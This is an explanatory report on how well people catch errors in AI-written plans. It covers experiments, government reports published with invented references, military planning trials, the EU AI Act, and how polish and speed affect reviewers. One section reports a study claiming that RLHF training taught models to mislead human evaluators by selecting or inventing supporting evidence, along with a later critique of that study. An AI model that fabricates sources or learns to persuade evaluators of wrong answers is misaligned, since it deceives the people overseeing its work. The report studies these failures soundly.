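| Biro and colleagues | 20 primary care doctors | Drafted replies to patients | Factual errors and harmful omissions | About 33% |
| *CARE* | 3 clinicians | Medical summaries, with the source | Omissions | 50% |

Each study defined a catch differently, so the average of the right-hand column, about a third, is not a meaningful estimate of how many AI errors people catch. The online participants only had to answer "no" to a question about trust, without naming the fault, so somebody who distrusted everything would have scored 100%. The programmers had to find the defect and repair it. The doctors had to correct a draft before sending it, and the three clinicians had to highlight what a summary had left out.

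The clinicians also had the source document and knew they were looking for omissions, whereas Biro's doctors had no source document to compare with the drafts. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* collects human catch rates from other publications, which range from about 25% to 92% and vary with the difficulty of the task and access to the source document. Someone who approves a plan at work is usually closer to the position of Biro's doctors, because the documents needed to check it, such as the lease, staff list or permit records, are somewhere else.

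The rates also depend on which errors the studies used. The online participants saw three flawed plans, the programmers saw six silent defects between them, and the doctors saw four flawed drafts. Recruiting more people would make these rates more precise, but only for the same few errors. Dissanayake and colleagues' overall rate would have been 32% instead of 39% without the billing task, and 46% without the timetable task. Nobody has drawn a random sample of the errors in real workplace plans, so there is no way to know which of these rates is typical.

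Most of the table also lacks false-alarm rates. People distrusted the bad currency plan 16% of the time, but the same people distrusted the good plan for Japan 19% of the time, so the 16% is little evidence that they could tell a bad plan from a good one. Without a false-alarm rate for the doctors, for instance, it is hard to say how much of their correcting came from noticing errors and how much from a habit of rewriting drafts.

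The studies also differ in the models they used. He and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already old when their paper came out. Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4o write the plans for their experiment on reviewers' questions, then inspected the plans by hand and showed every participant the same versions. Dissanayake and colleagues don't name the model behind their agent, and they acknowledge that a controlled agent working on short tasks doesn't capture what current agents can do.

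The model's age matters less in a study with seeded errors, because the researchers choose the error and the model writes only the text around it. It matters more in the study by He and colleagues, where the model itself produced the flawed plans. Models in use at the end of 2026 would be much less likely to leave out a card lookup. Reviewers would see fewer flawed plans, but the remaining errors might well be harder to spot than the ones in these experiments.

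## How have flawed AI-assisted plans passed review in practice?

Outside an experiment, people learn that a review failed only if someone later finds an error in the plan. That has happened with at least three large public plans since 2025, two in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador and one in South Africa. The known errors in all three are invented references.

| | Health Human Resources Plan | Education Accord | Draft National AI Policy |
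|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Newfoundland and Labrador | Newfoundland and Labrador | South Africa |
| Writers | Deloitte, a consulting firm | Two education professors, with input from committees | Officials in the communications department |
| Who released it | The health department | The authors and the education minister | The communications department, after Cabinet approved it for public comment |
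| Length | 526 pages | 418 pages | 86 pages |
| Published | 29 May 2025 | 28 August 2025 | 10 April 2026 |
| Exposed in the press | 22 November 2025, after 177 days | 12 September 2025, after 15 days | 25 April 2026, after 15 days |
| Invented references found | At least 4 | At least 15 of about 450 | At least 6 of 67 |

### A plan to staff the health service

The government of Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million for a plan to deal with the province's shortage of nurses and doctors. The government's announcement, *Provincial Government Releases Health Human Resources Plan* (2025), describes more than 100 recommendations and ten-year staffing projections for 21 occupations. The health minister and the head of the provincial health service endorsed the plan in the announcement.

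Nearly six months later, The Independent, a local news outlet, reported in *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I.* that Deloitte had cited at least four papers that did not exist or appeared not to. One was cited for the claim that recruitment and retention payments save money in the medium and long term. Martha MacLeod, a retired nursing professor whom Deloitte listed as a co-author, said her team "never did do a cost-effectiveness analysis" and never had the financial data for one. A second paper was cited for the claim that hiring locally is usually cheapest. Gail Tomblin Murphy, who was listed as an author, had worked with only three of the six others listed. A third was cited for the uncontroversial claim that respiratory therapists in acute care had more work and stress during the pandemic.

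Some of these references matter more than others. The province would probably do nothing differently if the claim about respiratory therapists had no source. But a government that believes retention payments save money may budget for savings it never gets. That claim about payments may still be true, but the paper Deloitte cited for it doesn't exist.

Deloitte told the Canadian Press that AI did not write the report but was "selectively used to support a small number of research citations" (*Feds defend $1.1-million Deloitte contract for AI advice after firm admitted mistakes*, 2025). It did not answer questions about what that meant. The firm corrected the citations and stood by its recommendations, saying the corrections did not affect its findings.

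Chris Bruce, a resident who complained to the province's accounting regulator, called this "a very backwards way to do research" in The Independent's *Accounting watchdog to investigate Deloitte over fake citations in $1.6M healthcare report*. Researchers are supposed to read the literature first and draw conclusions from it. Bruce's objection casts doubt on Deloitte's reassurance that correcting the citations leaves the findings unchanged. If the consultants wrote their conclusions and then asked an AI system for supporting papers, the findings would be unchanged only because they had never depended on those papers. Deloitte hasn't said whether it worked in that order.

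The province changed its contract templates within ten days of the story, according to The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed*. Suppliers must now declare every intended use of AI, and the government may audit it. The regulator opened an investigation but found that it had no jurisdiction, as Brake (2026) reported in *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report*. The province had signed with Deloitte Inc., a consulting company that the regulator doesn't oversee, rather than with the accounting firm Deloitte LLP. The health department still defends the plan, saying that its long-term value lies in the forecasting model, which the false citations did not affect.

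### The Education Accord

The accord was a ten-year plan for the province's schools, colleges and universities. Anne Burke and Karen Goodnough, professors at Memorial University, led the work, which took 18 months and cost more than C$755,000. Academics at the same university found the false references soon after publication. One of them, the political scientist Sarah Martin, spent days going through the document. One reference was to a 2008 film, *Schoolyard Games*. According to the CBC report that Price (2025) excerpts in *Canada*, the film does not exist, but the same citation appears as a template in a University of Victoria style guide. The guide's first page warns that many of its citations are fictitious.

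The education minister at the time, Bernard Davis, replied that the errors were a very small fraction of the citations and did not damage the document's credibility. Fifteen out of 450 is about 3%, but that counts only the errors people had found. Plagiarism Today noted in *Education Plan Cites Nonexistent Sources* (2025) that a real source may not support the claim attached to it. The percentage also treats every reference as equally important. James LeBlanc, a physicist at the university, told The Independent (*PCs 'not prioritizing' review of AI policies following Education Accord scandal*) that some of the accord's key statements rested on a single reference, which was fake.

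The origin of the errors is less clear than in Deloitte's case. Davis called the idea that AI had generated the accord "preposterous". The two professors at first blamed final editing and formatting, according to the radio station VOCM, and later said they could only assume that the mistakes happened within government. In November, after a change of government, the education department described the false references as "generated by AI" in a statement to The Independent (*PCs suggest A.I. errors in Education Accord originated within government*). No public account establishes who used AI or at what stage. The government took the accord off its website and hired an outside firm to check every reference.

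### South Africa's policy on AI

South Africa's Cabinet approved its draft AI policy for public comment in March 2026. The organisation Article One wrote to the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, about problems with the draft on 24 April, and News24 reported the next day that it contained fictitious references. Malatsi withdrew the policy on 26 April. He said the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had compromised the draft's credibility, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026).

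The department suspended two officials, who acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the document without telling anyone. The source of the false references has not been established. The department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, told a parliamentary committee that they came from a Chilean document that officials had translated from Spanish. Moonstone reported in *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* that when the committee's chairperson asked whether fictitious references had passed from that document into the policy, Jordan-Dyani would not confirm it.

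Malatsi told the committee that nothing in the policy's substance had raised concerns, and admitted that "we did not individually go through the verification of each reference", according to ITWeb. Checking all 67 references would probably have taken one person a day or two. The department has since appointed seven outside experts to examine the policy's positions, evidence and references. The new draft was due in January 2027, but Malatsi now promises it by March, as Schutters (2026) reported in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*.

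In the same month, South Africa's home affairs department suspended two officials over AI-invented references attached to another Cabinet-approved document, its white paper on citizenship, immigration and refugees, according to TechCentral (2026).

Some of these failures reflect trust in people or firms rather than automation bias. The ministers who approved the policy did not know that officials had edited it with ChatGPT. They trusted their staff, much as the government of Newfoundland and Labrador trusted a well-known firm. A warning about AI would have done little for approvers who did not know it was involved, but checking the references would have exposed the problem regardless of who or what had produced them.

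### Why the known cases are about references

Anyone with a search engine can check whether a paper exists, and a denial from its supposed authors settles the matter. Invented references also point to AI, because language models are known for producing them. A wrong assumption has none of these features. Suppose a staffing plan underestimates how many nurses will leave the profession, and the province runs short of nurses in 2032. By then people could blame pay, a pandemic, emigration or a change of government, and hardly anybody would ask what a reviewer had overlooked in 2025. If somebody did, the mistake would look like an ordinary human misjudgement.

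The known cases are therefore a biased sample. If AI tools had put 50 invented references and 50 wrong assumptions into published plans, and outsiders had found 20 of the references but only one of the assumptions, invented references would make up about 95% of the known errors but only half of all errors.

The reaction to the staffing plan suggests how strong this effect can be. On the day of its release, the province's nurses' union, which had taken part in the consultations, argued in *New Plan Fails to Grasp the Full Crisis in Public Healthcare Staffing* (2025) that the plan did not adequately address the shortage. The union has its own interests, and its complaint doesn't prove that the plan contained an error. The minister could simply disagree with the complaint because it was a matter of judgment, but the four papers indisputably did not exist, and the government rewrote its contract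 templates because of them.

Publication also affects which flawed plans are discovered. These were public documents on contested subjects, with bibliographies, and academics and journalists had reasons to read them closely, whereas a company's plan for moving a warehouse has no bibliography and no outside readers. Timing may matter too, since The Independent exposed the staffing plan ten weeks after the accord's false references made the news, by which time people in the province had learned what to look for.

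The cases prove that invented references can get past consultants, departments and a Cabinet, but we can't use them to estimate how often this happens or to identify the most common errors. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted plans governments have published. The experiments used shorter and simpler material, but they are a better guide to missing steps and wrong assumptions.

### Attack plans in the US Air Force

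An organisation can avoid the selection effect by judging every plan instead of waiting for complaints. The US Air Force did this in 2025, in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software and human staff both drafted courses of action, which are alternative plans for a military task.

In DASH-2, held that summer, the software drafted attack plans about 400 times faster than the staff did, but some of the plans would not have worked (Breaking Defense, 2025). Major General Robert Claude said that a human would have to stay involved for the foreseeable future "to make sure they're all viable".

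In the next experiment, DASH-3, the software did better than the human teams. According to the U.S. Air Force, the software took under a minute to produce options that accounted for risk, fuel, timing and routes, and 97% of the best system's options were viable and tactically valid. Human teams took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met that standard. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that at least one of the programs also produced more options than the humans did, with fewer errors.

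The comparison somewhat favors the software because it sets the best of several programs against typical human performance. The figures also come from the director of the Air Force team behind the work. Even so, the gap between 97% and 48% is very large, and an account of AI planning that included only Claude's complaint would be out of date. The improvement since DASH-2 could reflect better software, an easier task or different scoring.

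Both results concern drafting plans, not reviewing them. If the DASH-3 figures hold in real operations, a commander who distrusted the best program and used the staff's plan instead would end up with an unworkable option far more often, which is the risk of underreliance. The commander would still want to catch the 3% of the program's options that are unworkable, and it is not obvious who could. People whose own options work about half the time may have trouble spotting the few bad ones among a machine's, although drafting a plan under time pressure and judging a finished one are different skills.

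### What EU law asks of a human overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems and mentions automation bias by name. High-risk systems include those used for certain listed purposes, such as selecting job applicants, grading students or assessing credit, and those that serve as safety components in regulated products such as lifts.

The article mainly applies to providers, the companies that develop such systems. They must design a system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must also supply it in a form that lets the overseer understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the article calls automation bias.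 This last requirement applies particularly to systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Neither article sets a catch rate or requires anyone to measure one. Reviewers might still approve most of the flawed plans they saw, even if their organisation trained them, warned them about automation bias and let them reject any output. Parasuraman and Manzey's review showed that awareness alone is a weak protection. Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, requiring, with some exceptions, that two competent people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

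The Act would have done little about the cases above, even if they had happened in Europe. Editing a policy or finding citations for a staffing plan is not normally a high-risk use, and the Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. The high-risk duties are also not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until they apply, there will be no evidence of whether a legal duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias helps them catch errors.

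## Why does polished text pass for sound planning?

A reviewer can see that an AI-written plan is orderly, grammatical and confident long before working out whether it would succeed. Language models produce polished text easily, so a flawed plan can be as well presented as a sound one. The polish can still sway the reviewer, because text that is easy to read tends to feel true and because careful writing used to suggest careful thinking. Experiments give some support to both ideas, but much weaker evidence that polish alone makes people miss errors in plans, because most experiments also changed the length, confidence or content of the text.

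### Ease of reading and judged truth

Processing fluency is the ease with which people read and take in information, and they tend to mistake it for truth or quality. Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested this in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which were easy to read, and the rest were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder. The students judged the harder statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones significantly more often. Legibility probably caused the difference, because every statement had the same form and its colour had no bearing on whether it was true.

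The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations. If you picked one clear statement and one faint one at random, the clear one would seem truer roughly 54% of the time, compared with 50% if clarity had no effect. Repeating a statement, which also makes it easier to process, has a larger effect, averaging 0.49 standard deviations across 70 studies, or roughly 64% on the same measure.

The usual explanation is that people who can't recall the answer judge a statement by how easy it is to process. Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021) write in *Metacognitive experiences as information* that fonts, handwriting, the clarity of a recording and the familiarity of a speaker's accent can all change that ease. A clean layout and plain sentences could plausibly make a plan easier to process too.

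People can also unlearn the habit of treating ease as a sign of truth. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) taught participants to associate ease with falsehood instead, and found that this worked better when the ease came from colour contrast than when it came from repetition. But this learning needs feedback, which reviewers at work seldom get quickly.

Legibility alone is a weak explanation. The students judged single lines about places many of them had never heard of, while a plan's reviewer has several pages and usually knows something about the work. An effect of 0.13 standard deviations couldn't by itself explain the high miss rates in the studies of AI-written plans, code and messages.

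### When polish was worth something

Relying on polish was once fairly sensible, because people willing to put effort into the prose were often willing to put it into the plan too. A project manager who had rewritten the schedule three times would probably have noticed if the plasterers were due before the electrician. The time a plan took to arrive was a similar cue. Neither was proof, since a good writer could make a bad plan look sound, but both were a reasonable starting point for a busy reviewer.

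In a hypothetical set of 200 plans, half are sound. Of the sound plans, 80% are polished, compared with 30% of the unsound ones, so polish is a useful but unreliable cue. Everybody then starts using a language model, which makes polish easy to produce, and 95% of both kinds are polished.

| | Sound | Unsound | Share that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: polished | 80 | 30 | 73% |
| Before: unpolished | 20 | 70 | 22% |
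| After: polished | 95 | 95 | 50% |
| After: unpolished | 5 | 5 | 50% |

Before the change, 80 of 110 polished plans (73%) were sound. Now 50% are, which is what a reviewer would have guessed without looking at them. A reviewer who approved every polished plan and rejected the rest would have caught 70% of the unsound plans before the change, while rejecting 20% of the sound ones. That reviewer would now catch 5% of the unsound plans.

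In this example, the ratio of the polish rate among sound plans to the rate among unsound plans fell from 80/30, or about 2.7, to 1, though unsound plans became no more common. By Bayes' rule, a reviewer who sees a polished plan should multiply the odds that it is sound by that ratio, so polish no longer changes those odds.

The same reasoning applies if the model writes much better plans than people do. Suppose 90% of its plans are sound and nearly all of them are polished. A plan is then 90% likely to be sound whether or not it is polished. A reviewer who knew about the 90% but still gave polish its old weight would think a polished plan was 96% likely to be sound, and so would expect 4 bad plans in 100 instead of the actual 10.

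### Complex prose in scientific papers

Something similar has happened in science. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online, usually before peer review. They trained software to detect abstracts that a language model had probably helped to write. They then scored the complexity of the writing, counting longer sentences and words as more complex, and checked which preprints posted since 2023 had reached a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

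More complex writing was associated with a better chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI help, but with a worse chance among AI-assisted papers, although these were more complex on average. The pattern held in all three preprint collections and among 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference, where the researchers measured merit by reviewers' scores instead of publication.

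This goes further than the worked example, in which polish only stops being informative. The reversal may have occurred because authors with weaker results relied more on the model, or because reviewers recognised the style and marked it down. Kusumegi and colleagues didn't control who used a model, so they can't tell which explanation is right, and they acknowledge that their results don't establish cause. They also ran their detector only on abstracts, and it would almost certainly have missed authors who edited the model's text heavily.

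Complex writing is harder to read, so the study is about prose as a sign of effort and provides little evidence about processing fluency. It also gives some reason for optimism about reviewers. If complex AI-assisted prose had reliably fooled them, it should have improved a paper's chances. But peer reviewers are specialists whose job is to find fault, and someone approving a rota between meetings may not read as critically.

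### Longer, more confident and more persuasive text

Length is one of the easiest parts of presentation to test. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 online participants how likely it was that a model's answers to exam and trivia questions were correct. In the main test of wording, 179 of them saw explanations in every combination of three lengths and three levels of stated confidence. The long explanations were about 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones were 24 to 34. The third and shortest kind gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

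Participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The probability that a person gave a higher rating to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest responses, where 0.5 is chance. The analysis gave moderate evidence of no real difference between the two. The models' internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78 on the same measure.

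Stated confidence also had a strong effect. When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants' ratings were more accurate. Confident language becomes misleading when a model uses the same tone regardless of its internal confidence.

Most participants lacked the knowledge to check the answers. When they overruled the model on the multiple-choice questions, they were right only 33% of the time. The results therefore come from people who had little besides the text to go on. Some reviewers are in the same position for some parts of a plan, such as a project manager looking at the electrical work.

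The evidence for persuasive style is weaker. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict whether someone earned above a certain income or whether a student had passed a course. Everyone saw a few facts and a model's prediction. Some also read an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive, while others got no explanation. The explanations were about equal in length and reading level.

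The four groups were about equally accurate. Explanations made people follow the model more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, so the benefit and harm could largely cancel out in overall accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, the more persuasive explanations seemed to make it harder to tell right predictions from wrong ones. However, the extreme versions used exaggerated and manipulative language, whereas a typical AI-written plan has an even, professional tone.

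*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a one-sided version of this result. Explanations helped overall, but only by raising the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), by contrast, the kind of explanation had no detectable effect on confidence or trust, and participants followed correct advice much more often than incorrect advice.

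Observations of people using or assessing language models are consistent with the idea that appearance matters, but they can't prove it. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, which could hide factual errors. They also reported an overwhelming workload, and counting citations is much quicker than looking them up. An invented reference therefore gives a claim false support and also makes the whole document look better researched.

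Anthropic's *AI fluency index*, in which fluency means skill at using AI, compared 1,209 conversations that produced a finished item, such as a document or an app, with 8,621 that didn't. In the conversations that produced one, users were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question the model's reasoning. They put more effort into directing the work, though, and were 14.7 points more likely to clarify their goals. The company's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* describes the data as correlational. Users may have tested the finished item outside the conversation, where Anthropic couldn't see it.

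### Did training make wrong answers more convincing?

Developers train models on human approval, which might also teach the models to look right instead of being right. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model then learns to produce whatever the second one scores highly. If raters like confident, well-organised answers, the training will reward those qualities.

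For a time, the best-known evidence was an experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), in which people judged the outputs of small models before and after RLHF. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each question about a long story, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes for each program. The table shows how often they approved a wrong output, counting only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

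| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model trained for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models had barely become more accurate. On the stories, they had learned to select or invent supporting evidence.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and cast serious doubt on what had caused this, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The training program had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the story, so it could reward answers for being plausible but not for being correct. When the critics fixed these problems and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% in the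 one setting they retested.

They didn't repeat the part with human evaluators, and they still accept that training on approval can create an incentive to mislead. The original result therefore still supports a narrower claim, that people approve more wrong answers when a model has had little to learn except how to persuade. It is poor evidence about ordinary training. It also isn't clear that polish explains the result, because the programs that fooled more people after training were also less readable.

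### Trust in a rewritten plan

Two experiments deal more directly with plans. In Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, 30 online participants judged plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms. In one part, participants could choose one of two steps and ask the language model to rewrite the plan from there. Half of the model's plans were wrong, with or without rewriting.

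Average trust in the planner was 4.45 on a seven-point scale after the rewriting and 3.85 for the same model without it. Participants made the right decision on 69% of the rewritten plans and 76% of the ordinary ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. The trust ratings also weren't a fair comparison, because participants rated the ordinary planner just after learning whether its plan was right, but they weren't told this about the rewritten plans. The possible rise in trust is worth testing again with more people. Even a firm result would be about whether a second attempt reassures people, not whether polished text does, because the model was changing the robot's actions rather than improving the prose.

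### Six layouts for the same answer

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six ways of laying out a model's reasoning. Their 50 participants, recruited through university classes, worked on arithmetic, factual or logic problems. All six versions of each solution originally reached the correct answer. The researchers then planted one error in some of them.

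In the plan format, the model first wrote a plan for solving the problem and then solved it. In the plain format, it went straight through the steps. In another format, it broke the problem into smaller questions and answered them in order.

| Format | Preferred overall | Correct solutions marked as wrong | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
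| Majority answer from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Smaller questions | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| Reusable template | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

Participants preferred the plan format by 13 votes to 11. They also reported errors in 19.2% of its correct solutions, compared with 7.7% for plain text. These false alarms suggest that participants were, if anything, too suspicious of the plan format, and don't show that it led anyone to approve a mistake.

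In separate results on planted errors, participants picked the faulty step in 57.1% of the flawed solutions in the plan format and 95.5% of those in plain text. Someone who sensed a problem but chose the wrong step counted as a failure, so these percentages don't exactly measure how often participants noticed an error.

The gap in locating errors is much better evidence than the gap in false alarms. The false-alarm percentages are consistent with about 5 in 26 correct solutions for the plan format and 2 in 26 for plain text, and chance would produce a gap at least that wide about four times in ten. The percentages for locating errors are consistent with about 12 out of 21 for the plan format and 21 out of 22 for plain text. Fisher's exact test on those counts gives p ≈ 0.004, although comparing the two most interesting formats out of six makes a striking difference easier to find.

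Participants were roughly right about which format served them best. They gave plain text the highest average rating for how far they would rely on it, and more of them chose it as the best format for detecting errors than chose any other. They preferred plans by only two votes, and the plans were introductions to short puzzles. Nobody had to judge whether staff on a ward or a building site could carry them out.

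### Does clear structure help the reviewer?

Good presentation also helps reviewers. They can check a numbered list more easily than a rambling paragraph, and if a plan has a column for the person responsible, they can easily spot an empty cell. FEMA's guide calls for this kind of order, and it would be unreasonable to demand badly organised plans to keep reviewers alert.

The objection is partly right. The format built from smaller questions was highly structured, yet participants located 90.5% of its errors, nearly as many as in plain text. Readers can test the answer to each small question separately. The plan format covers the same material twice, once as an intention and once as a solution, which may have given readers more text to search but no more content to check. Lim and colleagues didn't test that explanation, and the formats also differed in length, wording and detail.

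Chen and colleagues' participants judged 88% of plans correctly when the model's plan came with an explanation, up from 76%. Each explanation told them outright whether the plan was right, so the improvement is evidence that people use the answer when they have it, and that some still ignore it. It does not further support the argument above.

Structure can also hide an error, as when the currency plan grouped two trades under one step. Headings help when they expose something a reviewer can verify, such as a date, a quantity or a named person. A heading like "Risk management" over three general sentences mostly shows that the writer knew a plan should have such a section.

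In *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) discuss simulated societies in which language models play the people and give articulate reasons for what they do. They suggest that evaluators judge the record of actions and resources without reading those reasons. Someone reviewing a plan might similarly check a bare table of tasks, dates and staff before reading the narrative. The proposal is sensible but untested, and it would hide any assumptions that appear only in the prose.

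### Separating polish from length, confidence and quality

A polished plan is often also longer and sounds more certain. It may also be better, in which case trusting it more is no mistake. The experiments differ in how well they separate the effect of polish from the effects of length, confident tone and quality.

| Study | What varied | What stayed the same | What remains mixed in or untested |
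|---|---|---|---|
| Reber and Schwarz | Colour of the text | The form of the statements | Nothing longer than a sentence |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Length and stated confidence, separately | The model's answer | Longer text also gives more reasons |
| Marusich and colleagues | Persuasive style | The prediction, with length and reading level about equal | Exaggeration and manipulation |
| Wen and colleagues | The model's training | The problem, and the fact that both outputs were wrong | Content, evidence and style |
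| Chen and colleagues | Whether the model rewrote some steps | The share of plans that were correct | New actions, and what participants had just learned |
| Lim and colleagues | Layout | The problem and the model | Length, wording and detail |

Only Reber and Schwarz isolate the effect of ease of reading, and they tested it with sentences about cities. Marusich and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of style in a language model's text, and they found more reliance but no measurable loss of accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues show convincingly that length and confidence have separate effects, but they didn't compare good prose with bad.

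None of these experiments compared polished and rough versions of the same plan, with the same seeded errors. A proper test would match the two versions for length and stated confidence, randomly assign practitioners to one version, and count both the errors they caught and their false alarms, meaning sound parts they marked as wrong. If polish only made people more willing to approve, both counts would be lower for the polished version. If it made them worse at telling errors from sound parts, they would catch fewer errors without a matching drop in false alarms.

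## What does fast production do to the quality of review?

An AI can write a plan within seconds, and that speed could affect the review whatever the quality of the prose. Reviewers may judge a plan partly by how quickly it was written. Fast drafting can also give them more plans than they have time to check, and if most of those plans are sound, reviewers may get into the habit of approving them.

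### Do people trust a quick answer more?

*Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven online studies with a total of 1,928 people. In the first two, participants imagined predicting students' success or a company's sales with help from either a colleague or an algorithm. Some predictions came "immediately" and others "after a long pause". Participants thought slow predictions were more accurate than quick ones when they came from a colleague, but less accurate when they came from an algorithm.

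The third study suggests a reason. About 81% of participants asked about a person thought that predicting sales was difficult, while 79% of those asked about an algorithm thought it was easy. On a seven-point scale of accuracy, participants rated a colleague's slow predictions at 4.85 and quick ones at 3.34. They rated an algorithm's quick predictions as slightly more accurate than its slow ones (4.91 versus 4.69). They believed that the slow algorithm had put in more effort, but did not rate its predictions as more accurate. When the researchers described a prediction as very difficult, participants rated slow answers as more accurate than quick ones, averaged over colleagues and algorithms.

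The effect was small for algorithms, but it still influenced people's choices. In the last study, 200 people saw an algorithm's forecasts for English football matches, each with a response time of either 1 to 3 seconds or 11 to 13 seconds. They then chose three forecasts and earned 5p for each one that came true. Quick forecasts made up 63.5% of their choices.

In another of the studies, participants rated how likely they were to disregard the algorithm and ask a colleague. The average rating was 3.90 for slow predictions, 3.48 for quick ones, and 3.54 among people who knew nothing about the speed. It therefore seems that slowness reduced trust in the algorithm, while quickness earned it no extra trust because people expected a quick response.

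A more recent experiment with a language model suggests the opposite. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues had 240 people use GPT-4o for writing or advice. Its answers began to appear after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the group. The 2-second group rated the answers less thoughtful (5.76 out of 7) than the 9-second and 20-second groups did (6.09 and 6.11). It also rated them less useful than the 9-second group did. Trust ratings didn't differ significantly. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking, and 14% suspected a technical fault.

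The results are compatible if people think writing and giving advice are harder for a machine than predicting sales. Users' expectations about speed may also have changed since 2020, now that some models pause to reason before answering. Neither explanation has direct support, and it's unclear which result applies to plans. A manager who believes that planning takes thought might trust a plan less if it was produced in four seconds.

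Both papers studied people's opinions of an answer, and neither measured how well people checked one. Efendić and colleagues gave participants predictions about the future, which the participants could not verify. Tan and colleagues planted no errors for participants to find. The two papers therefore offer little support for the idea that reviewers miss errors because a quick answer impresses them.

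### When twelve plans arrive instead of four

The effect of volume is easier to work out. Suppose a reviewer has six hours a day and a thorough review takes 90 minutes, so they can review four plans thoroughly. An AI system then makes drafting so easy that twelve plans arrive each day, and the reviewer gives each 30 minutes. One plan in five is flawed, as before. The catch rates below are illustrative assumptions.

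| Per day | Four plans | Twelve plans |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each plan | 90 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Flawed plans that arrive | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 30% |
| Flawed plans caught | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Flawed plans approved | 0.32 | 1.68 |

Over a five-day week, the reviewer now approves 8.4 flawed plans instead of 1.6, a more than fivefold increase. Tripling the number of plans would have raised the figure to 4.8 even if the reviewer had stayed just as thorough, and the rest of the increase comes from the lower catch rate. The reviewer also catches 3.6 flawed plans a week instead of 2.4, so an office that counted only the plans it sent back might conclude that its reviews had improved.

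Better plans could make up for this, but the share of flawed plans would have to fall from 20% to 3.8% to bring flawed approvals back down to 0.32 a day. If the reviewer somehow kept the 60% catch rate, a fall to 6.7% would be enough.

The target is easier to reach if an organisation cares about the share of approved plans that have a flaw. If the reviewer never rejects a sound plan, that share rises from 9.1% to 14.9%, and cutting the flaw rate to 12.5% would bring it back to 9.1%. The share is the better measure when the extra plans replace work that people would have done without a plan, but the daily count matters more when each flawed plan adds a new way for somebody to get hurt.

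Reviewing four plans thoroughly and approving the other eight unread would lead to 1.92 flawed approvals a day, slightly more than if each plan got half an hour. Making the eight wait would keep flawed approvals to 0.32 a day, but the queue would grow by eight plans daily.

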